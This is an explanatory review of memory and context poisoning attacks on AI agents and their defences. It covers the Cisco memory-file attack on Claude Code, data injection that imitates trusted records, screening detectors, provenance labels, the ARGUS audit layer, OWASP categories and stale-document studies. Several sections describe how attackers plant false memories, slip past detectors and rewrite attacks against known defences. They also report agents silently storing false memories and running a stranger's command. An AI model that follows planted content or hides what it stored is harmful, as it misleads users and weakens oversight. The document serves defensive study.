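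Cisco researchers demonstrated a way to alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across all of a user's projects. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an untrusted code repository and approved installing its packages. Code that ran during the installation then overwrote the agent's memory files. In later sessions, the agent recommended storing a secret key directly in shared source code and gave no security warning.

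The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system instructions, where they carried great authority. Anthropic removed user memories from the system instructions in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any program running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

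Anthropic's position has some force, because an attacker who can already run code on a developer's computer can do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. The case is better evidence of how far an agent will follow a false memory than of how easily a stranger can plant one. A Cisco researcher, writing for OWASP, called the change the right fix for the attack path the team had found, but argued that other tools may still trust stored memories by default. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler describes how one poisoned record could spread between users and subagents (helpers that a main agent starts), though the demonstration stayed on one user's computer.

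The field evidence shows that companies try to plant memories, and the laboratory evidence shows that a skilled attacker often can. Neither shows how often planted memories harm people in ordinary use.

### Screening what the agent writes

Operators can look for signs of poisoning in an agent's behaviour, but by then the poisoned record is already in the memory store. Screening is meant to block such records before they are stored. A useful screen also has to let genuine memories through, so how often it wrongly rejects them is as important as how often it catches poisoned ones.

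Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection detectors on their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless inputs. CommandSans caught 52.3% of attacks but flagged 45.0% of harmless inputs, and DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks. PIGuard rarely flagged harmless inputs but caught only 38.3% of attacks. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory poisoning modestly improved two of them but did not improve PromptArmor.

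When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 100 of every 100,000 incoming items were hostile, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and flag about 999 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be genuine. It also caught only 42.5% of attacks with no visible command, compared with 84.4% of more obvious ones. A false statement about company policy can look exactly like a true one, so a detector that sees only the text cannot tell them apart.

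Narrow rules work better against an attack the operator already knows. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request suggesting that one patient's data was stored under another's name. It caught 261 of 270 attacks on the health agents but none of those on the shopping or question-answering agents. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught some attacks on every agent, but on one set of health records it also rejected 34 of 50 harmless requests.

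Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks of the answer, the code and known attack patterns. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned records but left the memory useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a stricter threshold would not have separated good records from bad ones. The model used to judge the records had rated well-phrased attacks as trustworthy.

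Screening records one at a time can also miss those that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later event triggers them. Yang and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which filters admitted such records.

### Labels, confirmation and separation

A harness can record where text came from instead of judging the text itself. The simplest version marks outside content as untrusted and tells the model not to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this worked very well for some models and badly for others. It cut GPT-5.5's rate of storing false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 4.6%, and reduced the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to zero. The rate was still 69.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

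Carefully optimised instructions, without the marks, did better on those two models but were much less effective once the team redesigned the attack with knowledge of the defence. The share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 stored rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Models given the instructions still saved memories when users directly asked them to, so at least the most obvious kind of false rejection was rare.

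These defences all depend on the model's compliance, whereas the harness would enforce a provenance rule like the one for order numbers. The refund agent's harness might accept preferences only from the customer's own messages and contact addresses only from the retailer's policy pages. The planted review would then fail however convincing it was. Both Dash and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking provenance, but neither measured how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate memories it blocks. Such a rule would be difficult to apply when a customer forwards a courier's email and asks the agent to remember the new delivery address.

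Provenance also fails when the recorded origin is wrong or missing. The links Microsoft found put a company's words into the user's input field, so a harness would probably record the user as their source. Compaction can merge several sources into one summary with no single origin. In the Claude Code demonstration, the hostile code changed the memory files directly, which would have bypassed any check on the agent's own writes.

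Operators can also have users confirm what the agent stores. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar defense, in which the user asks the agent to report what it checked and did. For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that succeeded without the user being told fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the user would have had to notice the report and delete the record. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of unreported successes fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%. A harness that asks for approval before each write would not depend on the agent reporting accurately, provided that it shows the exact text of the record. Users who see such requests many times a day may approve them without reading, which this experiment did not measure.

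Giving each user a separate memory store removes the route that MINJA relies on. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still take over the victim's account, but that is much harder than sending ordinary requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that private memory also limits the damage from a successful attack, whereas a shared store or a summary compiled across many agents can affect all of them at once. Separate stores don't stop a hostile email or document, which reaches the victim's own store through the victim's own agent. They also prevent agents from learning from one another's cases. A retailer could reduce that loss by keeping customer memories private and letting staff approve the few general lessons that go into a shared store.

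## How planted context differs from prompt injection and other input attacks

The planted review in the refund agent's search results contains a false statement about where customers must claim large refunds, but no instructions for the agent. An operator who finds the review could reasonably report it as a prompt injection, and might then try a remedy such as a detector for hidden instructions. The detector would probably miss the review.

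### The neighbouring attacks

- Direct prompt injection: a user types instructions that override the operator's.
- Jailbreaking: a user gets a model to break its safety rules. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* gives jailbreaks as the standard example of direct injection.
- Indirect prompt injection: someone hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them.
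- Training-data poisoning: someone tampers with the text a model learns from, and the fault ends up in the model's weights.
- Tool-description poisoning: someone writes or alters the description that tells the model what a tool does and when to use it.

Planted context is the adversarial form of context poisoning.

| Attack | Who writes the content | Does it contain an instruction? | How long it persists | What it changes |
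|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Yes | Usually one conversation | Whose instructions the model follows |
| Jailbreaking | The user | Usually | Usually one conversation | Which safety rules the model keeps |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Yes | Usually until the content leaves the context | The task the agent carries out |
| Training-data poisoning | Anyone who can alter the training data | Not necessarily | Until the developer retrains the model | The model's weights |
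| Tool-description poisoning | The tool's supplier, or someone who has tampered with the tool | Often | As long as the tool stays connected | Which tool the agent calls, and how |
| Planted context | An outsider or another user | Not necessarily | From one response to as long as the store keeps the item | What the model treats as true, or what it does |

The difference in persistence affects the repair. According to *ASI06*, an unofficial guide to OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, a poisoned model needs retraining, whereas an operator can repair a poisoned memory by deleting entries. But the operator also has to find any copies of those entries, as the MemoryDojo experiments showed.

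A successful indirect prompt injection is also a case of context poisoning, because the hidden command is a harmful item that someone planted in the context. The dispute is over whether all context poisoning is prompt injection.

### The argument that they are the same thing

The case for treating them as one problem has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Prompt injection and context poisoning both arrive through untrusted content.
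2. Both succeed because models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. The same defences therefore suffice for both.

A program can send a database a command separately from the values it applies to, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools for AI agents, reports that language models have no clean equivalent, according to OWASP's latest entry on prompt injection. The system instructions, the user's message and the retrieved documents all reach the model as one stream of tokens.

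Four versions of the refund example put the argument to the test:

- Hidden command: a product review tells the agent to send the refund to an outside account.
- False fact: the planted review gives a false address for claiming large refunds.
- Command saved to memory: an email leads the agent to store a rule that it must copy an outside address into every refund confirmation.
- Expired document: the retailer's own page still gives the old 60-day return period.

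| Case | Does it arrive through untrusted content? | Does the model mistake data for an instruction? | Would a perfect instruction detector stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False fact | Yes | No | No |
| Command saved to memory | Yes at first, but later from the agent's own store | Yes | Only if it also checks the store |
| Expired document | No | No | No |

The argument applies to the hidden command but not to the false fact. The harness retrieved the review as information, and the model correctly treats it that way, but the information is wrong. Training a model to separate instructions from data more reliably would therefore not stop this attack.

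The saved command satisfies both premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because blocking the attacker's next email has no effect on a rule that is already in the store. OWASP's article on Cisco's Claude Code demonstration applies both ideas to the same result, calling it "persistent prompt injection" and, a few paragraphs later, a clear example of memory and context poisoning. The hostile code had also reached the agent's hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points), and its influence could survive a reboot. An operator in that position needs a way to remove what was planted as well as a filter for new input.

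The expired page involves no attacker. The retailer wrote it, it was accurate, and the agent is right to trust the source. But some of the same measures help with both expired and planted records. In the interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler notes that a persistent instruction may be either a stale rule or a successful manipulation, and recommends recording where memories come from and giving them expiry dates. An expiry date takes effect even if nobody has worked out whether the record is stale or planted.

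### False data that looks like a trusted record

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that falls between a hidden command and a plain false fact. The attacker's text imitates the format of data that the software generates itself, such as a message's sender name or the result of an earlier tool call, but contains no command for the agent. The model then treats this text as a reliable record.

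They write the context as instructions I and data, and divide the data into a trusted part D_T, which the tools or the agent generate, and an untrusted part D_U, which outsiders can write. The attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted part. In an instruction injection, the model's output is almost the same as if that text had been among the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

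In a data injection, the output is almost the same as if the text had been among the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

Here, ∥ means that one text is embedded in the other. The false refund address fits neither equation, because the model can correctly classify the review as untrusted data and still treat the address as correct.

Choi and colleagues class data injection as a new kind of indirect prompt injection, which supports using a single name, but their results are evidence against relying on a single set of defences. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50.0%. Across six models without those defences, data injection succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON data and 33.3% to 100.0% on web page data.

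The attack also worked on six real products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In one demonstration, a user told a coding agent to apply only a fix that the project's maintainer had recommended. The agent instead ran a command from a stranger's comment that imitated a maintainer's. By default, the coding agents asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they displayed was based on the same misreading, so the user had little reason to refuse.

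### Which defences carry over

Marking outside text as untrusted is a defence against the hidden command, though how well it works depends on the model, as it did with sleeper memories. Marking can help with false facts only if it makes the model more sceptical of everything inside the marks, and an agent that distrusted every search result would be of little use. It does not help with the expired page, because the retailer's own documents would not be marked.

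Choi and colleagues explain that a classifier trained to find phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions will miss a data injection, which contains no such phrases. A second kind of filter checks whether the agent's proposed action matches the user's request. It also fails, because the agent is still doing the user's task, but with the attacker's data. If a customer asks where to claim a refund and the agent gives the attacker's address, the action still matches the request.

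Data-flow tracking can block an attack without recognising it. The harness labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the labels when the agent copies or combines data. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The policy might let the refund tool accept a bank account only if it comes from the customer's order record. Even if the model tried to obey the hidden command, no money would then reach the outside account.

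Choi and colleagues list this among the few defences that can prevent data injection, but only with a fine-grained policy. One label for a whole email is too coarse, because the mail service supplies the sender's address while the attacker writes the body. They say sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach, needs a fine-grained policy too. Unpredictable identifiers also help, but only for data arranged in labelled fields. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted one of the attacks because it gave the parts of a web page random names that an attacker couldn't guess.

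Labels that separate trusted from untrusted data are easy to lose. Habler uses "trust laundering" to mean mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the result passes as normal input. Compaction can do this too, by accident or because an attacker planned it.

Data-flow tracking can restrict an agent's actions, but even with perfect labels it can't ensure that the agent's answers are true. The refund agent bases its reply on whatever the search returned, including the review with the false address. Keeping all untrusted text out of replies would block that address, but it would also exclude honest reviews. The harness could instead show the customer that the address came from another customer's review, which would give them a reason to doubt it, though they would still have to check it themselves.

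Limits on what the agent may do apply in all four cases because they don't depend on the cause of the error. Respan describes OWASP's advice to give each operation the fewest permissions it needs and to have fixed code recheck high-impact actions just before they run. For example, a payment tool that rejects refunds above $500 without a manager's approval will do so whether a hidden command or an expired page led the agent to request one, but it will still let smaller wrong refunds through.

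### ARGUS: an audit before the agent acts

In some tasks, an agent can't treat outside text purely as data. To pay a user's latest electricity bill, it has to take the amount and the account from the bill. To do what Alice asked in her email, it has to follow instructions in the email. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on such tasks. For example, an attacker can use a note on the bill to request a second payment to another account as a service charge. A filter that permits only the tools the task needs won't stop this, because paying the bill requires the payment tool.

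ARGUS, published in May 2026, is a layer of software that checks an action just before it changes anything. It works as follows:

1. At the start, it records the system instructions and the user's request as trusted, and extracts three limits on the task from the request.
2. Whenever the agent reads something, ARGUS adds the text to a graph that links each item to the action that brought it in. A small model labels each passage as benign or anomalous, according to whether it fits the task and whether earlier benign evidence supports it.
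3. When the agent proposes an action such as a payment, ARGUS traces each detail, including the payee and the amount, back to the passages that support it.
4. If a detail rests on an anomalous passage, or on nothing, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support the same value.
5. It also checks the whole action against the limits from the user's request. If either check fails, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

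The agent can still see the anomalous passages. In early experiments, deleting them made the agent worse at its tasks, since many were harmless.

To test ARGUS, Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 attacks by combining 40 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack with eight types of attack. The table gives results for ARGUS and some of the eight defences they compared it with.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack-free tasks with a blocked action | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
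|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | – | 1.00 |
| Marks around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% | – | 0.96 |
| Reminder that outside text is only data | 33.1% | 90.0% | – | 0.95 |
| Only the tools the request needs (ToolFilter) | 8.8% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 0.81 |
| Classifier for injected instructions (InjecGuard) | 12.8% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 1.56 |
| Comparison with a masked rerun (MELON) | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 1.27 |
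| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 1.24 |

Marks and reminders did not reduce successful attacks, which rose slightly, possibly by chance. MELON stopped more attacks than ARGUS but left the agent unable to finish a third of its ordinary tasks. ARGUS lowered the task completion rate by 5 percentage points, or two tasks out of 40. It also cut the attack success rate on three older benchmarks, from 38.1% to 5.0% on the best known of them, AgentDojo.

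Stopping an attack did not usually enable the agent to complete the user's task. Under attack, the agent completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for both the agent and the auditor, so the figures may differ for current models.

Most of ARGUS's protection comes from labelling passages. When the team treated everything the agent read as benign, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. ARGUS therefore still depends on a model to judge which text looks wrong, although that model, unlike an ordinary detector, can consult the history of the task.

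The team also gave attackers the full design of ARGUS and the records of how it had blocked each attack. The attacks they rewrote with this information succeeded 5.9% of the time. Most types of attack barely improved, but the success rate of attacks through messages from another agent rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, probably because such messages normally carry claims about what someone else has authorised. Each rewritten attack ran only once, and an attacker who could keep trying might do better.

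One rewritten attack used a forged invoice. The only account in the evidence was the attacker's, and every detail of the payment matched the invoice, so ARGUS approved the payment. Weng and colleagues say that auditing actions can't catch this kind of attack, and they suggest signed records, checks with the issuer and comparison across records.

The expired return policy would probably pass for a similar reason. The page is official, it supports a refund on day 45, and the refund is what the customer asked for. ARGUS might not audit the false refund address at all, because it checks tool calls that change something, and the agent gives the address in an ordinary reply.

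### How OWASP and MITRE draw the boundary

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks for AI agents introduced in December 2025, divides these attacks among several categories. Hidden prompts that turned workplace assistants into tools for stealing data are an example of ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers tampered tools and other components, so a poisoned tool description fits most naturally there. ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers memory attacks that change behaviour long after the original interaction.

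In principle, goal hijacking changes the agent's goal, while context poisoning changes the information it uses. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* classes planting false knowledge in documents, memory or the context window as ASI06, so the false refund address belongs there even though it contains no command. But Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* lists poisoned documents as one route to goal hijacking, so a planted page containing a command fits both categories.

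OWASP also has a list for LLM applications, which it revised in August 2026. According to Respan, that list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools, memory and downstream effects. Many real incidents are borderline, and OWASP advises reading both lists. In the LLM list, Prompt Injection now includes attacks that persist in memory, and Data and Model Poisoning now covers retrieved data. A third entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, covers attacks on similarity search, many of which work without instructions. A single hostile page in the retailer's document collection could fall under all three entries.

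ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, lists two variants of context poisoning, one through memory and one through a message thread. Both work by prompting the model, so an analyst could correctly record prompt injection as the method and context poisoning as the effect in the same incident. Neither variant covers a false page in a document collection. MITRE lists poisoning of the model itself separately, among the preparations for an attack.

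A catalogue of adversary techniques would not include a page that was written honestly and has since expired. In OWASP's LLM list, the resulting wrong answer would count as Misinformation, which covers credible but incorrect output whatever its cause. Respan reports that OWASP sorted 6,639 recorded incidents for the 2026 edition and based a quarter of the ranking on them and the rest on a vote of practitioners. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. The project's leaders attribute its low count to the effort teams put into defending against it. Because the Misinformation category groups wrong answers by their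 effect, the incident record does not show how many came from planted or expired text.

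## Documents and memories that are no longer true

The retailer's old 60-day return policy is wrong by October, even though its wording has not changed since August. Whether a text is stale therefore depends on when it is used as well as on its wording.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, express this with a validity interval I, the period during which a document's content applies. For any date t:

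g(t) = 1 if t falls within I, and 0 otherwise

The old policy page was true in August (g = 1) but no longer true in October (g = 0). When the retailer published it, no one knew when it would stop being true, as is usual with policies.

The harness also has to choose the right t, the date it compares with the interval. If the new terms cover only purchases made after the change, t should be the date of purchase, because a customer who bought a kettle in August still has 60 days to return it. Two customers who ask the same question on the same day in October may therefore need different pages.

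### Where the outdated information is

Several parts of an application can hold information that has expired, and each needs a different repair.

| What is out of date | In the refund example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The 60-day page is still in the collection | Remove the page or mark it as expired |
| Search index | The retailer has edited the page, but the search still uses chunks stored before the edit | Rebuild the index |
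| Cached answer | The harness reuses a reply it generated for the same question in August | Clear the cache when the policy changes |
| Tool result | The agent looked up the order at the start of a long chat, and the customer has since cancelled it | Repeat the lookup before paying |
| Memory | A stored note contains the customer's previous address | Revise the note |
| Model weights | The model learned the 60-day period in training and answers without searching | Put the current page in the context |

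An operator can test for outdated knowledge in the model's weights by asking the question without any retrieved documents. If the model gives the old answer, its training knowledge is out of date, though the documents may be too. If it answers correctly without the documents but wrongly with them, the documents caused the error.

Even strong models often have outdated information in their weights. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical recommendations that experts had reversed. On 33 reversals that were years old, the models scored between 88% and 100%. On 87 recent ones, they scored from 61% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder for reasons other than their recency.

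Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated weights, and it works if the retrieved page is current. In one test, each of six open models answered at least 86 of 87 recent questions correctly when given an up-to-date document and told to follow it.

### Wrong voting dates from public chatbots

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with election questions. Its founder, Gardner (2026), writes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the wording came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

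NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that its own comparison with the web version had produced similar results.

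The wrong Michigan deadlines could have come from a page about an earlier election, from the model's training, or from neither. NPR's report does not distinguish stale retrieval from stale training knowledge, and the 13.9% also includes answers that were never correct. When chatbots made similar mistakes in 2024, Anthropic attributed them at least partly to outdated training knowledge, telling the Associated Press that its model was "not trained frequently enough" to provide real-time election information (*Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections*, 2024).

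Fixing the first cause would mean adding a missing page to the chatbot's sources, while fixing the second would mean removing a page that gives the wrong deadline. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to save the text each chatbot retrieved and check whether the wrong deadline appears in it.

### One outdated document against a correct answer

Controlled experiments can separate the causes. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal changes was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

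The team first asked each question with no document. They then asked it again with one outdated document in the context and counted only the answers that had been correct the first time:

P = correct answers that the outdated document overturned / all answers that were correct without it

They call this failure "stale-document poisoning", which in the terms used here is stale context.

The outdated document overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's when it had a neutral label that gave only its year. The rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt also told the model to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. In the other three fields, the rates with the neutral label alone ranged from 15% to 44%.

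Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did much better in other fields, losing 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, although these samples are small.

The higher rates partly measure how well the model follows instructions, because those prompts told it to follow the document. Operators have a good reason to give such instructions, since they want current pages to override outdated knowledge in the model's weights. The rates under neutral prompts are better evidence that the model itself misjudges old text, but they also come from one-line recommendations, which lack the details that might reveal a real page's age.

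A false label can also mislead a model. When the team labeled the outdated document "most current" and gave no other instruction, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 37% to 61%, while the rate for Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. A harness that introduces every search result as the company's latest policy mislabels any old page it retrieves in the same way.

### Old and new versions together

A search often returns both the current and the outdated version of a fact. To study this, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and extracted facts that had changed. They used these to build *HoH*, a set of 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. In tests on 10,000 of the questions, a model scored 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for saying it didn't know.

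Outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant passage. The models tended to give a confident wrong answer when the search found only the outdated version, but their answers often expressed uncertainty when it found neither the outdated nor the current version.

Retrieving the current passage along with outdated text did not solve the problem. The table compares contexts of seven passages each. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

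| Passages in the context | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current passage and six distractors | 88.0 | 80.9 | 70.2 |
| The current passage, its outdated version and five distractors | 63.9 | 49.2 | 33.4 |

The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The order of the passages also affected scores, but in opposite directions for different models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.1 with the newest passages first and 51.2 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5 7B scored −2.8 and 44.0. An operator who orders passages to suit one model may have to reorder them after switching to another.

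Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison on agent memory. Each context had four numbered statements, and the prompt included the rule that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower-numbered one on the same subject. One condition had the current fact and three unrelated statements, and in the other the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. With the obsolete version present, accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors across both models, the model chose the obsolete value.

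The team acknowledges a weakness in that test. The benchmark's facts are invented, so the "obsolete" statement is often true in the real world. One memory gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers Beaumarchais may be relying on its training instead of mishandling the dates. HoH probably has a milder form of the same problem, since Meta gives December 2023 as the end of Llama 3.1's training data and the Wikipedia changes came later. But training knowledge cannot explain the whole effect, because the models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment could already give the current answer and still switched away from it.

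### Why a date is not enough

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether models could use dates to decide when a document applied. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed exactly when the old advice had ended. Each model saw the same old document twice, and only the stated date of the question changed. On the first date the document was still valid, and on the second it had expired. The measure was the difference between how often the model gave the old answer on the two dates:

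G = R(valid) − R(expired)

A model that always switched at the right time would have G = 1, and one that ignored the change would have G = 0. Two other versions of the test stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
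| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models could evidently compare dates, but a document's date shows roughly when its content began to apply, not when it stopped. A summary of the old legal doctrine would have been almost forty years old in 2023 and still correct, but by 2025 it would have been wrong. To detect the change, a model must have information about the later decision and connect it with the document. If the document has an expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates.

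Experiments on the internals of the two large models support this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question, then copied the model's internal state at that date from one run into the other. This changed the preferred answer to match the copied date. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare.

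Asking a model whether a document is out of date is also unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When told to follow the outdated document, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided. A model's warning that a document is outdated is therefore weak evidence that its answer will reflect the warning.

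### Ranking by date, expiry dates and links

The easiest remedy to add to an existing search is a preference for recent documents. Ahmed and colleagues took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and rescored each document d as follows:

s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I_sup(d)

Here, r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I_sup(d) is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one version replacing another.

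Suppose the retailer's pages date from 2016 to 2026. The 60-day page is from 2021 and has a similarity of 0.84, so it scores 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.67. The 30-day page is from 2026 and has a similarity of 0.80, so it scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and ranks first. If someone corrects a typo on the old page in 2026 and the system records that as the page's date, the old page scores 0.92 and returns to the top, unless the new page gets the extra 0.1 for mentioning what it replaced. If both pages were written in 2026, the formula gives both the same score for age, because it uses only the year.

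In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, this ranking reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were correct. In every case, more than half the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, it reduced the rate by at most 4 points, and one of the four results got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the ranking never selected the current document.

Favouring recent pages can also hide good ones, because many correct pages are old and haven't needed to change. In the HoH tests, a search engine with no time preference returned at least one outdated document in its top five results for 88% of questions. Favouring recent documents cut that to 50%, but it also cut the share of questions with a useful document in the top five from 87% to 70%.

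A stated expiry date avoids this, since a ten-year-old page with no end date keeps its place. Ahmed and colleagues recommend recording effective dates, validity intervals and links from each document to its replacement. At the retailer, whoever publishes the 30-day page would also have to set an end date on the 60-day page and link it to the new one. The harness could then apply g(t) in ordinary code and leave out expired documents, so the model would not have to compare dates. This would help most with small models, which often ignored the expiry date even when the prompt stated it.

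The difficulty is keeping the records accurate. The near-perfect results come from 50 items whose end dates the researchers had verified, and a company with thousands of pages may not know which ones conflict. If nobody knows when a page will expire, the operator can set a review date, but that date is a guess. Setting it too early removes pages that are still correct, and setting it too late leaves expired pages in use. Links help when one page formally replaces another, but they miss a copy of the old rule in a staff guide that nobody updated.

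### The cyclist with a broken leg

Outdated memories are harder to notice than outdated documents, because people rarely mention that something they said months ago is no longer true. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such cases in *STALE*. In their main example, a user tells an assistant that they bike to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the same user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The assistant should then stop recommending cycling for the commute, even though the second message doesn't mention it.

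The benchmark asks about each case in three ways:

1. Recognising the change: does the user still commute by bike? The assistant should realise that the earlier memory has probably stopped applying.
2. Resisting a false premise: since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike? It should question the assumption.
3. Acting on the change: can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week? It should avoid cycling even though the request mentions neither the bike nor the injury.

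A customer could ask the refund agent the second kind of question by writing, "I'm on day 45 of my 60 days, so where do I send the kettle?" The customer's own wording contains the expired 60-day rule.

*STALE* has 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. In half the scenarios, the new remark concerns the same subject as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the assistant has to infer a consequence, as with the broken leg. *STALE* places both remarks within 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens. A model graded the answers, and in a sample of 240 it agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

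The table averages the two kinds of scenario. The last two rows add memory software to GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognises the change | Resists the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
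| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any model without added memory software. It usually recognised the change when asked about it directly, but it accepted the outdated assumption in most questions that contained one. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

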